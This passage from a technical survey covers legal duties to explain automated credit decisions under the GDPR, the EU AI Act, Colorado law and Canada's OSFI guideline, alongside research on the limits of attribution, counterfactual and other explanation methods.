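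A second Austrian court asked an expert what the company should disclose, and the expert's answer came close to publishing the model. It included the personal data the company had used, the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check these, the company would also provide a list of scores calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

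The CJEU instead started from the purpose of the right. People need the information so that they can express their view of an automated decision and contest it. The explanation must therefore describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, in a concise and intelligible form. A complex formula doesn't meet this standard, nor does a detailed description of every step. The CJEU added that the complexity of a model doesn't excuse a company from explaining it.

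For a credit profile like CK's, the CJEU suggested it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. This is close to the counterfactual explanation that Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017. But the CJEU left the decision to the Austrian court, and it also required the person to be able to understand which of their data the company had used. "You would have got the loan with a debt of 2" might not meet this requirement because it doesn't mention income. The bank could meet it by giving several alternatives, including some that change income.

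Other methods could also meet the duty if the bank explained their results in plain words. An attribution would show the applicant which data counted and how much. A surrogate would be harder to defend, because a rule that only approximates the model may not be the one "actually applied". The bank's own formula has only two terms, so the objection to complex formulas might not apply to it. An additive model with 30 curves would need a summary.

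A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austria had a law that normally denied access in such cases, but the CJEU held that EU law doesn't allow this. A judge could therefore receive the full formula and use it to check whether the few counterfactuals given to the applicant were true.

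The right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing. According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the CJEU held in an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that a credit score can itself be such a decision if another company "draws strongly" on it. So a bank can't necessarily avoid the duty by having an employee sign off on whatever the score suggests.

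### The right to explanation in the EU AI Act

Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers decisions that people take part in. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, such as one that assesses people's creditworthiness. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone, and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't give the same right, so the GDPR may be more important for a fully automated refusal of credit.

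No explanation method can meet this duty alone. SHAP values show what influenced the score, but not whether the loan officer could overrule it or whether the officer had other reasons. The bank would have to describe how it makes its decisions, and could use an attribution or a counterfactual to explain the model's part in them. This is partly what Yao calls a role-explanation.

Article 86's start date is not obvious. The AI Act's general start date was 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed the rules for high-risk systems. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as access to essential services and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in regulated products. However, SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* places the delayed requirements in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter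 III and warns companies not to assume that every deadline has moved.

Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so if the delay covers only those three sections, the right has formally applied since August 2026. But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the article that classifies them is in one of the delayed sections. A bank could therefore argue that applicants can't use the right until December 2027, while an applicant could reply that the system is already listed in Annex III. A cautious bank would prepare its explanations now.

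### Duties to applicants and to supervisors

Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that, from 1 January 2027, Colorado will require banks to disclose that they use AI in decisions that affect customers, show people all the data the AI used to refuse them, and let them correct mistakes. The state's Department of Law has since adopted rules that also cover loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

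A bank needs good records to meet the duty to show data, and an explanation method cannot replace them. SHAP can show that rental history mattered, but not where the bank got it. PYMNTS points out that in the United States, an applicant's rights can depend on how the lender obtained a rental record. Two applicants with identical data and SHAP values could therefore have different rights.

Supervisors need information about the model as a whole. Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) supervises banks and federally regulated insurers. Its Guideline E-23 on model risk covers AI models and takes effect on 1 May 2027. OSFI expects institutions to rate each model's risk and to match the strictness of their reviews and monitoring to that rating. The guideline does not give a refused applicant the right to an explanation.

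The bank's reviewers, like the model validator, need a global explanation rather than a SHAP chart for one applicant. They also need documentation and test results, which even a readable model doesn't supply.

| Duty | Who gets the information | Attribution | Counterfactual | Full formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US reasons notice | Applicant | Yes, if it covers the factors actually scored | Not if it leaves out a principal reason | No, because it doesn't pick out the reasons |
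| GDPR | Applicant | Possibly, in plain words | Probably, if it also shows which data the bank used | Not if it is complex |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Applicant | Only for the model's part in the decision | Only for the model's part in the decision | No |
| Colorado law | Applicant | No, because it requires the data | No, because it requires the data | No, because it requires the data |
| Canadian guideline | The bank's reviewers and OSFI | As one piece of evidence | As one piece of evidence | Yes, together with test results |

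Starting from the law narrows the choice of explanations considerably, ruling out some that would suit the model well. But none of the legal duties specifies a method, so a bank still has to decide whether, for example, SHAP gives accurate reasons for its kind of model.

### What lawyers thought of real explanations

State and colleagues tested whether legal experts would accept the output of existing methods. They contacted about 30 specialists in the GDPR and automated decisions, received nine usable questionnaires and held six interviews. Participants played the legal consultant of a bank that had used a random forest, a model made of many decision trees, to refuse a loan. The bank's explanations had to suit an ordinary customer.

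Every participant saw a global SHAP chart and two of three local explanations: a local SHAP chart, a table with two counterfactuals from a method called DiCE, and a pair of rules from a method called LORE. The pair gave the rule behind the refusal and a rule that would have led to approval. Participants judged explanations of two refusals, one of a customer who really was high-risk and one of a customer who wasn't. Whether the customer was high-risk had no clear effect on their answers.

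The lawyers found the explanations hard to understand and incomplete, and State and colleagues could not say that any one method complied with the GDPR. Global SHAP did worst, largely because it contained nothing about the customer's own case. One participant suspected that the chart was misleading, because they didn't believe that moving money from savings to a current account would improve anyone's chances. The chart may have described the model correctly, in which case the fault the participant noticed was in the model, not the explanation.

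A small majority of participants thought the DiCE counterfactuals would help a customer contest the decision, while views on local SHAP were evenly split. Participants generally considered both local methods inadequate for checking whether the decision was lawful and fair. One wrote that the counterfactuals seemed "great to make a customer happy", since the customer could improve their finances and apply again, but that they didn't help assess the risk of discrimination.

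This comment points to a weakness of counterfactuals for legal purposes. The CJEU based the right to an explanation on the right to contest a decision, but an applicant who hears that a debt of 2 would have been acceptable learns how to satisfy the bank's rule but not whether the rule is justified. Participants in two of the interviews argued strongly that an explanation should include a justification as well as an account of how the model works. None of the methods can provide a justification, because they describe only what the model does.

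Only four people judged LORE and six judged DiCE, so the study is too small to rank the methods. Lawyers may also be stricter or more confused than the customers the bank would write for. The study's practical advice was to combine global and local explanations, add plain text to the charts, and let readers open further layers of detail.

### Whether developers can turn a policy into an explanation

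Most companies will ask developers to do this work. *Policy alone is probably not the solution* (Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 194 students on a graduate course, most of whom had worked or interned in data science or software engineering. The students had to explain a cheap device that screens photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, which can cause blindness. Each wrote a global explanation for users such as nurses and an individual explanation for patients or others affected by a result. The task took about eight hours.

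In the first experiment, 124 participants received a written policy as guidance. Some got a single sentence from the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, and others got the same sentence with a detailed list of requirements. The policy's stated purpose was either to help people work with AI or to preserve their dignity, or it had no stated purpose. In the second experiment, the other 70 participants all received the detailed list, and their grades depended on following it.

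The wording and purpose of the policy made almost no difference. Participants mostly wrote about what they already knew, such as the model's accuracy, and 98% of the individual explanations highlighted parts of the eye image, often without saying what the highlighting meant. Grading improved compliance with most requirements, but even then only 20% of participants reported which personal data the device had used, and 47.1% explained how to report misuse or harm. Only four individual explanations in the two experiments met the policy's requirement that a 13- or 14-year-old be able to read them.

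The researchers judged that 88% of the explanations would make no sense to someone without expertise in machine learning. One participant gave a patient the SHAP values for the top row of pixels as a list of numbers. Grading hardly affected such problems, but it led more participants to consider how people would use the device, especially in the explanations for nurses, since the policy required them to write about the device's limitations and possible misuse.

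A few participants with the same training wrote good explanations. One told the patient in plain language that they had a serious condition that could lead to blindness and should seek urgent care from an eye specialist. The clinicians Nahar and colleagues consulted preferred even shorter explanations, without the highlighted images that nearly everyone had produced.

These results are strong evidence that developers need help applying a policy, but weaker evidence about regulated industries, because a bank or a device manufacturer has lawyers, compliance staff and customers to consult, and the students had none. The researchers also judged the explanations themselves, without testing them on nurses or patients. They had interviewed both groups beforehand, so their judgement was informed, but some patients might have understood more than the researchers expected.

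An earlier experiment was more encouraging about the policies themselves. In *Regulating Explainability in Machine Learning Applications* (2024), Nahar and other co-authors described how people with backgrounds in AI and in policy spent ten weeks trying to write a usable explainability policy. Each week they revised the draft, tried to comply with it or get around it, and discussed the results. They found that they had to decide what would count as evidence of compliance while still writing the policy, and that studies with human subjects were an important form of evidence.

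The group concluded that people with limited experience in policy design can write a meaningful policy in a moderate amount of time. The later experiment drew on this kind of research for its detailed policy, but developers still produced poor explanations. A requirement that is clear to the people who spent weeks discussing it can still be too little help to a developer reading it for the first time. Nahar and colleagues recommend that policymakers suggest concrete techniques, such as interviewing users, and that courses have students revise their explanations for different readers.

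### Reasons that satisfy the law but tell people little

Critics object that a lender can comply fully and still leave the applicant almost as puzzled as before. The US rules make this easy because, under the CFPB's commentary, a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against someone. A notice can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the period was too short. The lender must also disclose a factor such as the age of the applicant's car if it was a principal reason, even when its connection with creditworthiness is unclear.

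The refused loan applicant's notice could therefore contain only the words "income" and "debt". It would be accurate and complete, but it wouldn't show the applicant that paying off 8 of the debt would be enough. If the bank starts from the law and stops there, it has no reason to add this. Nahar and colleagues saw the same attitude in their experiments, where some participants produced text that met the wording of a requirement but did little to serve the requirement's purpose.

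One reply is that people can contest a decision without fully understanding it. A participant in the study by State and colleagues said of local SHAP charts that customers would know where to inquire further even if they didn't understand the explanation. Another said that a lawyer's main concern would be an efficient procedure, whether or not people understand the rules. The GDPR supports this to some extent, since it also gives people a right to have a human intervene in an automated decision.

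The reply works well for factual errors. Suppose the applicant earns 52, but the bank recorded 30 by mistake. They need to see the recorded figure and have a way to correct it, but they don't need to know that the formula multiplies income by 0.04. With the right figure, they would score 2.08 − 1.0 = 1.08 and get the loan. The word "income" on a US notice might make them suspicious, but it wouldn't reveal the error. Under Colorado's law, the bank would have to show them the data, so they could see the mistake.

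It works less well when the data are correct and the applicant thinks the rule is unfair. To argue that the bank shouldn't count medical debt like any other debt, they would need to know that it does, and preferably why. To show discrimination, they would need to know how the bank treats other people, and an explanation of a single refusal doesn't include that. State and colleagues conclude that people must understand how a model works and why it reached a decision before they can contest it.

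The CJEU's position is between these two. People must be able to understand the reasons for a decision before they contest it, but they don't need to understand the algorithm. An applicant in the EU can therefore demand more than the two words on a US notice, but a bank could meet that demand without arguing that its rule is fair.

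## Whether one method can answer many questions

A bank that uses decision trees for credit scoring can add Tree SHAP and get exact attributions almost immediately. Choosing a method because it suits the model makes sense if the attributions are useful to most people who ask about the model. If the applicant, the loan officer and the auditor each need a different calculation, the bank can't judge the method until it knows their questions.

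### One attribution for opposite models

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied methods with two properties that people often treat as reasons to trust them. The first is completeness. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for a case and its average output over a set of baseline cases:

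φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₘ = *f*(*x*) − average of *f* over the baseline.

The refused loan applicant's attributions of −0.8 and −0.2 add up to −1.0, which is the difference between their score of 0.2 and the average of 1.2.

Some models, like the loan formula, add up a separate function of each feature. A method is linear if it gives each feature of such a model the attribution that feature would get if its function were the whole model. Under a linear method, income's −0.8 stays the same whatever function the formula applies to debt. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

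These properties don't guarantee that an attribution shows what would happen if a feature changed. Take a model with one feature, *z*, a baseline of 0 and a case where *z* is 1. Completeness alone fixes the attribution, because it must equal the output at 1 minus the output at 0. The models *f*(*z*) = *z* and *g*(*z*) = 4*z* − 3*z*² both output 0 at 0 and 1 at 1, so *z* gets an attribution of 1 in both. Near 1, they behave in opposite ways:

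| *z* | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *f*(*z*) | 0 | 0.90 | 1 | 1.10 |
| *g*(*z*) | 0 | 1.17 | 1 | 0.77 |

Someone who wants a higher output should raise *z* under the first model and lower it under the second. Many people would read the positive attribution as a reason to raise *z* under both.

The reverse can also happen. Suppose a third model matches *f* whenever *z* is at least 0.5, but falls in a straight line from 3 at *z* = 0 to 0.5 at *z* = 0.5. Near *z* = 1 it is identical to *f*, yet its attribution is 1 − 3 = −2. The attribution depends on the output at the baseline, which may be far from the case the user cares about. In a model with many features, linearity lets us repeat this construction for any one of them.

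Bilodeau and colleagues state the general result as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis might be that the model's output rises with a feature near the case, and the alternative that it falls. The user sees only the attribution and applies some rule, which may include tossing a coin. The rule's specificity is its lowest chance, over all the models that fit the null hypothesis, of correctly keeping that hypothesis. Its sensitivity is its lowest chance, over all the models that fit the alternative, of correctly rejecting it. For every complete and linear method and every rule,

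specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A coin toss achieves 0.5 for each, and the two models in the table show why no rule can do better on both. A rule must treat an attribution of 1 the same way whichever model produced it, so if it answers "rising" 70% of the time, it is right about *f* 70% of the time and about *g* 30% of the time. The same limit applies to whether a feature affects the output at all.

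The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary around the case, and the baseline must put some weight outside the range of changes the user is asking about. A single training example outside that range gives the baseline enough weight there. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour near the case with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition, but linear models don't.

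People do draw the inferences that the theorem rules out. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival results.

### Testing the theorem and asking the model directly

Attributions might work better on real networks than on the ones in a proof, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on eight datasets. Five were tables, including one of credit applications, and three were sets of small images. They trained ten neural networks on each dataset and explained 20 test cases per network. To find the right answers, they changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and ran the network again. They then checked if the attributions could predict whether raising a feature would give a higher output than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually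 sensitive to that feature.

SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly altered copies of the input, did much better on some of the tabular datasets. On images, where each pixel counted as a feature, all the methods performed about as well as guessing.

Both tasks concern small changes, so they favour methods that measure only the effects of small changes. A loan officer who asks why an applicant scored below average is making a larger comparison, for which completeness is an advantage. The experiments are good evidence against giving the officer's SHAP chart to the applicant as advice, but they don't show that the chart misleads the officer.

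For questions about changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task and then running the model on the inputs relevant to it. An applicant who asks whether a debt of 2 would be enough needs one run. Showing that a feature has no effect takes more runs. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether making one pixel up to 0.05 brighter can change a risk score by 0.01, and knows that the score never changes by more than the brightness does. If the score changes by 0.01 somewhere in that range, it must differ from its original value over at least a fifth of the range. A test at a random brightness in the range then has at least a 20% chance of detecting the change, and eleven such tests have more than a 90% chance.

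The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a similar test of ten pixels takes roughly 20,000 runs. The guarantee also requires a known limit on how fast the output can change, so even this direct approach relies on a fact about the model.

### Methods that look in different places

In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) offer a reason why attribution methods answer different questions. They show that eight popular methods all fit a linear model to a black box's behaviour on altered copies of a case. The methods differ in how they alter the case (the "neighbourhood") and in whether the linear model must match the black box's outputs or its slopes.

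| Method | How it alters the case | What the linear model matches |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Adds vanishingly small random amounts | Slopes |
| SmoothGrad | Adds larger random amounts | Slopes |
| C-LIME, a version of LIME for continuous features | Adds random amounts | Outputs |
| Integrated gradients | Shrinks all features together, down to zero | Slopes |
| Gradient × input | Shrinks all features together, very slightly | Slopes |
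| LIME and Kernel SHAP | Switch off combinations of features, with different weights | Outputs |
| Occlusion | Switches off one feature at a time | Outputs |

For example, the curve *g*(*z*) = 4*z* − 3*z*² can be explained at *z* = 1 by two different straight lines, each good for one range of inputs and bad for another. The gradient corresponds to the line 3 − 2*z*, which is almost exact at 0.99 but gives 3 at 0, where the true output is 0. A comparison with the baseline corresponds to the line *z*, which is right at both 0 and 1 but gives 0.5 halfway between them, where the true output is 1.25.

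Han and colleagues generalise this in a "no free lunch" theorem. Let *d* be the smallest worst-case error that any explanation of a given kind, such as a straight line, can achieve over all inputs. However accurate an explanation is in its own neighbourhood, its error reaches at least *d* in some other neighbourhood. To prove this, they take an input where the explanation is off by at least *d*, which must exist, and construct a neighbourhood that contains it. For straight lines and the curve *g* between 0 and 1, *d* is 0.375.

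This theorem is weaker than its name suggests, because the neighbourhood where an explanation fails may be one nobody asks about. The size of *d* also depends on the model. If a model is almost linear, *d* is close to zero and one explanation can serve nearly every purpose.

Han and colleagues propose choosing among the methods with a check they call model recovery, which requires the explanation of a linear black box to return the model's weights. For the loan formula, gradients, SmoothGrad and C-LIME return 0.04 for income and −0.10 for debt. The other methods, with zero as the reference point, return each weight multiplied by the applicant's value, which gives 1.2 and −1.0. Han and colleagues therefore recommend the first group for continuous features, or integrated gradients without its final multiplication. For yes-or-no features, adding small amounts makes no sense, so they recommend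 LIME, Kernel SHAP or occlusion. None of the eight methods passes the check for features with several separate values, such as number of children, and they suggest designing a new method for these.

The check is less conclusive than it seems. The products 1.2 and −1.0 are what income and debt contributed to the score, so they are exactly the numbers someone adding up the score would want. Han and colleagues' rule also depends partly on the problem, because once the type of data has narrowed the options, the user picks the neighbourhood that fits the situation.

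Their experiments show that a test of faithfulness can favour a method in the same way. They explained models trained on countries' life expectancy and on FICO's home-equity loans, then changed the features each explanation ranked lowest and measured how much the output moved. Methods that switch features off did best when the test replaced features with zero, while gradients and SmoothGrad did best when it added small random amounts. A developer who picks the highest-scoring method has therefore also chosen which question the explanation answers, perhaps without noticing.

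Different neighbourhoods also explain some of the disagreement between methods. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites research by Krishna and colleagues in which the median rank correlation between attribution methods was below 0.5. The taxonomy recommends checking that two attributions explain the same output in terms of the same features, use the same baseline and fill in unknown features the same way before treating them as contradictory. It then recommends measuring how much of the gap comes from estimation error. For the curve *g*, a gradient of −2 and a SHAP value of 1 are both correct, but they would fail the first check because they measure different things.

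### Stability and other aims

An applicant wants an explanation that shows what to change to be approved, while an auditor may want one that changes little between similar applicants. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) proves that no single attribution method can always do both.

Suppose a model approves anyone whose value on some feature is 40 or less, or 60 or more, and people can change their value by at most 10. Someone at 51 can reach approval only by raising their value, and someone at 49 only by lowering it, so a useful attribution must be positive for the first person and negative for the second. If the attribution changes gradually from one person to the next, it must pass through zero at 50, where it gives no direction even though that person could reach approval either way.

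Fokkema and colleagues find such failures for LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, and their result also covers counterfactuals. One solution is to return several explanations at once, so that the person at 50 learns about both routes. Wachter and colleagues had similarly advised offering several counterfactuals.

Retraining raises a different stability problem. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) consider features that carry overlapping information, such as income and debt-to-income ratio. Training a model twice with different random seeds can produce two equally good models, one that relies more on income and one that relies more on the ratio. A stable ranking must put the features in the same order for both models, so it is unfaithful to one of them. The only way to avoid this is to report a tie. Caraker and colleagues proved this result and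 checked the proof by computer. They call a ranking that allows no ties "complete", which is unrelated to the sense of completeness in which attributions add up. They also say that Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem shows that completeness and linearity can't coexist, but SHAP has both.

One study found unstable feature rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. The severity depends on the type of model. Boosting builds trees one after another, and the feature that the first tree uses can keep most of the importance. In a random forest, the imbalance shrinks as the number of trees grows. The study's remedy is to average SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models, which gives stable results but reports interchangeable features as tied.

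Caraker and colleagues rightly warn that the main reason on a US refusal notice could change with the random seed. But the notice has to give the reasons for the decision the bank made, so the bank should explain the model it used, even if another seed would have produced different reasons. A validator who wants to know which features matter for this kind of model in general should use the average across seeds. The two questions therefore need different calculations, even with one type of model and one kind of attribution.

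Changing the type of model can also change the reasons for a prediction, even when the prediction stays the same. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compares pairs of models that agree on a prediction. Across 20 datasets, 76.8% of the pairs differed on at least one of the three most important features, and 8.0% had none in common. In one example, a person's sex is among the top three features for a logistic regression but not for XGBoost, so an auditor would suspect only the logistic regression. Both explanations could be faithful, since two models can reach the same prediction in different ways.

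### Assumptions that make explanations informative

Defenders of general-purpose methods can object that Bilodeau and colleagues consider the worst case among a very large set of models. A bank has one model, which may be much easier to explain than the worst case.

The objection holds fully for linear models. Anyone who knows that the loan formula is linear can divide income's attribution of −0.8 by the applicant's distance from the average, −20, to recover the weight of 0.04, and can then answer any question about changes in income. The theorem also doesn't apply to gradients when the changes are small enough. At *z* = 1 the gradient is 1 for *f* and −2 for *g*, so it distinguishes the two models. But how small the changes must be depends on the model.

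Even when models are fairly simple curves, attributions can have the wrong sign for a sizable share of them. Consider models of the form *az*² − *z*, with *a* drawn from a standard normal distribution, and a baseline where *z* averages 0 and *z*² averages 0.6. At *z* = 1, increasing *z* raises the output if *a* is more than 0.5, but the attribution is 0.4*a* − 1, which is positive only if *a* is more than 2.5. In about 30% of draws, *a* falls between these values and the attribution is negative even though the output is rising. Bilodeau and colleagues prove a more general version of this result.

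Some conclusions from SHAP are safe if developers make extra checks. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) proves that a developer can drop a feature if its SHAP value is zero for every combination of feature values, including combinations that never occur in the data. It is not enough for the SHAP value to be zero only in the observed cases.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask more generally what a person learns from an explanation. Their definition works in steps:

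1. The person starts with a set of models they consider possible, such as all decision trees.
2. The prediction rules out every model that would have given a different output for this case.
3. The explanation may rule out more.
4. The explanation is informative if, on some random samples of other cases, the models that remain can produce fewer patterns of predictions than before.

This is a low bar, since an explanation passes if it reveals anything about how the model treats any region of other cases. Common methods still fail it when the set of possible models is large:

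| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the person knows |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function | Limits on the gradient and on how fast it changes |
| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | The tree's maximum depth |
| Counterfactual that may not be the closest | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function | The tree's maximum depth |
| Rule that holds for only a stated share of the cases it covers | A tree of any depth | The tree's maximum depth |

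The failures all occur because a very flexible model can fit an explanation through odd behavior in a tiny region and behave in any way elsewhere. Suppose a bank tells the applicant that a debt of 2 would have led to approval. With the loan formula, a debt of 1.5 would too, but with an arbitrarily deep tree, an applicant who paid off slightly more than the bank suggested might still be refused. More explanations don't solve the problem, because the model can fit any finite number of them in the same way.

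Two kinds of explanation are more informative because they cover a whole region of inputs. If the bank guarantees that a counterfactual is the closest one, the applicant knows that no smaller change would work. If a rule has no exceptions, which makes it a perfect anchor, everyone it covers gets the same prediction. Both are informative for trees of any depth, though the search algorithms used in practice don't guarantee the closest counterfactual.

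Günther and colleagues conclude that local explanations can be useful for every case only if the model is already simple. This comes close to Rudin's position, but a model can be simple in their sense without being readable. A neural network's gradients are informative if there is a known limit on how fast they change, even if the network has millions of weights that nobody can interpret. Conversely, their result for SHAP holds even for additive models, whose curves can be arbitrarily jagged. In such a model, SHAP correctly gives each feature's contribution, but only at one point on the feature's curve, and a reader would need to see the whole curve to know what happens nearby.

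The type of model therefore matters a great deal, but the usual taxonomies don't record the relevant facts. Knowing that a model is a decision tree isn't enough, because the result depends on the tree's maximum depth, and knowing that a model is differentiable isn't enough for gradients. A bank could find out these facts and give them to the auditor with the explanation.

The negative results also use a strict standard for learning, which counts only models that a person can rule out with certainty. Someone who considers wildly irregular models unlikely could learn more from the same explanation, and Günther and colleagues leave that case to future research. Their warning concerns high-risk decisions, and they accept that uninformative explanations can be useful for exploring data or debugging code, where a wrong hint does little harm.

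### Limits on length and on queries

Even an explanation that suits the question can be too long to read or take too much computation to find. In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) measures the complexity of a model or an explanation by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that reproduces it. An explanation of the whole model that is significantly simpler than the model must differ from it on at least one input. Otherwise the explanation would be a shorter program for the model, which contradicts the definition. This is a mathematical version of Rudin's argument about surrogates.

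A single error may not matter, and a huge neural network can compute something that a short program could compute too. In *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024) study when a small decision tree built from simple questions can approximate a complex classifier. They find that if there is even a slightly nontrivial guarantee on how deep the tree must be, some fixed depth is enough for any desired accuracy and any mix of cases, though a tree of that depth could still be too deep for a person to follow.

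LIME or SHAP may be unable to find a short explanation even when one exists. In *The Query Channel*, Karakaya and Ercetin (2026) treat each run of a model on an altered input as a message that carries a limited amount of information. Suppose 5 of the 50 regions in an image matter. There are about 2.1 million ways to choose 5 regions from 50, so identifying the right ones takes about 21 bits. If the image is divided into 200 smaller regions and 5 still matter, it takes about 31 bits. If each run supplies at most a tenth of a bit, a method needs at least 210 runs for 50 regions and about 310 for 200. When the required information exceeds what the runs can supply, the probability of error approaches 1 as the problem grows, whatever the algorithm.

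Karakaya and Ercetin also found a range in which the number of runs was enough for an ideal algorithm to succeed, but regressions like those in LIME and Kernel SHAP still failed. Asking for more detail can therefore make an explanation less reliable unless the number of runs also increases. Their analysis assumes that a few features account for most of the model's behaviour near the case and treats the rest as noise, so it applies less well to models where many features interact.

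Rao concludes that no regulation can secure unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can understand and negligible error all at once. The argument is loose, because the proof shows that a simple explanation of a complex model has some error, but not that the error is frequent or affects anyone. Many legal duties also concern one decision at a time, and a simple explanation of one decision can be exact even when the model is complex. For example, the bank can tell the applicant with perfect accuracy that a debt of 2 would have led to approval.

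Rao's more useful proposal is to set requirements for each purpose. These would specify which inputs the explanation must cover, how much error is tolerable, and what form and complexity are allowed. For the applicant, the bank might require a two-sentence explanation that covers only incomes and debts this person could realistically reach, with no error. For the validator, it might require a set of charts that covers all applicants, with a small error allowed. One explanation that covered every applicant without error could serve both people, but for a complex model it might be far longer than either could read. The bank would still need to check whether each requirement is achievable for its model, since an exact two-sentence explanation could be possible for a shallow decision tree but impossible for a deep one.

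## Whether an explanation should be true to the model or useful to the person

The student who sent a patient a row of SHAP values gave an explanation that may have been accurate but was useless to the patient. A friendly paragraph might have pleased the patient while misdescribing the model. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) describes how convincing but badly chosen explanations can lead people to follow flawed outputs, and how unfaithful or overly complex ones can lead them to reject good outputs. Anyone who adapts an explanation to its audience has to decide what it should be accurate about, and then how much accuracy to give up.

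### The model, the data and the world

An explanation is true to the model if it describes how the model turns inputs into outputs, and true to the data if it describes how the features and the outcome are associated in the records. It is true to the world if it describes what would happen if somebody acted on it.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, compared two kinds of Shapley value, which fill in unknown features either from all cases (interventional) or only from similar ones (observational). They trained a model on loans from the website LendingClub, ranked each applicant's features by both kinds of value, and set the top-ranked features to their averages one at a time. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. Observational values share credit among correlated features, including some that the model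 ignores, and changing those doesn't affect the output. The interventional ranking was almost guaranteed to do better on this test, because in a linear model a feature's interventional value is exactly how much the score changes when that feature moves to its average.

The observational ranking did best in their other test. They took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients, simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them, and counted how many of the 40 each ranking identified. A biologist looking for genes to study doesn't care which of several related genes one model happened to use.

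Neither kind of value shows how an action would change the real outcome. This hardly matters to the refused loan applicant, because the bank's model makes the decision and an explanation of the model shows how to get approved, though not how to avoid defaulting later. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, point out that people often expect such advice to affect the real outcome as well. If a model predicts a genetic condition from a patient's behaviour, treating the behaviour changes the prediction but not the condition. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) objects that companies market explanation tools for real-world decisions although, by default, the tools explain only the model.

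### A feature that helps without being informative

The model and the data can come apart even when the model is perfect. In an example that Haufe and several co-authors have used in different versions, the target is *z*, feature one is *z* + *d* and feature two is *d*, where *d* is noise unrelated to *z*. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives the best linear model for this version:

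feature one − feature two = (*z* + *d*) − *d* = *z*.

Feature one gets a weight of 1 and feature two gets a weight of −1, although feature two carries no information about *z* by itself. Such a feature is called a suppressor variable because the model uses it to remove noise from another feature.

Haufe and colleagues suggest blood pressure as a realistic case. Suppose a disease and aging both raise blood pressure, but the disease is equally common at all ages. A model can then predict the disease better by subtracting the part of blood pressure that is due to age. The table uses invented numbers for four equally common types of patient, with 1 for disease and −1 for no disease.

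| Patient | Disease (*z*) | Age effect (*d*, feature two) | Blood pressure (*z* + *d*, feature one) | SHAP for blood pressure | SHAP for age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| B | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| D | −1 | −1 | −2 | −2 | 1 |

Patients B and C have the same blood pressure, so the ill one can be told apart only by age. Interventional SHAP gives age all the credit for both predictions. Yet half of the older patients and half of the younger ones are ill, so a model that used only age could do no better than chance, as *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) notes for a similar example. Observational Shapley values don't solve the problem, since they still give age half the credit for patient B's prediction and blood pressure the other half.

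Haufe and colleagues list other methods that assign importance to suppressors, including gradients, LIME, integrated gradients, permutation importance and counterfactuals. The readable models Rudin recommends have the same problem, because in this example the model consists only of the two weights.

A developer debugging this model might decide that age has nothing to do with the disease and remove it. Accuracy would fall from 100% to 75%, because the model could only guess for patients B and C. A similar difficulty arises with images, where a model may have learned either to rely on a watermark as a shortcut or to filter it out. According to *Feature salience* (2026), attributions alone can't distinguish these cases.

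A researcher looking for a biomarker, a measurement that indicates a disease, would list feature two as a candidate and later find that it predicts nothing by itself.

Someone contesting a decision might see the weight on age and accuse the model of age discrimination. Haufe and colleagues answer that a model may use a protected attribute only to remove its influence from other features. In the table, older and younger patients get the same share of positive results. But patients B and C have identical blood pressure and get opposite results because of their ages, so a rule against any use of age would forbid this model.

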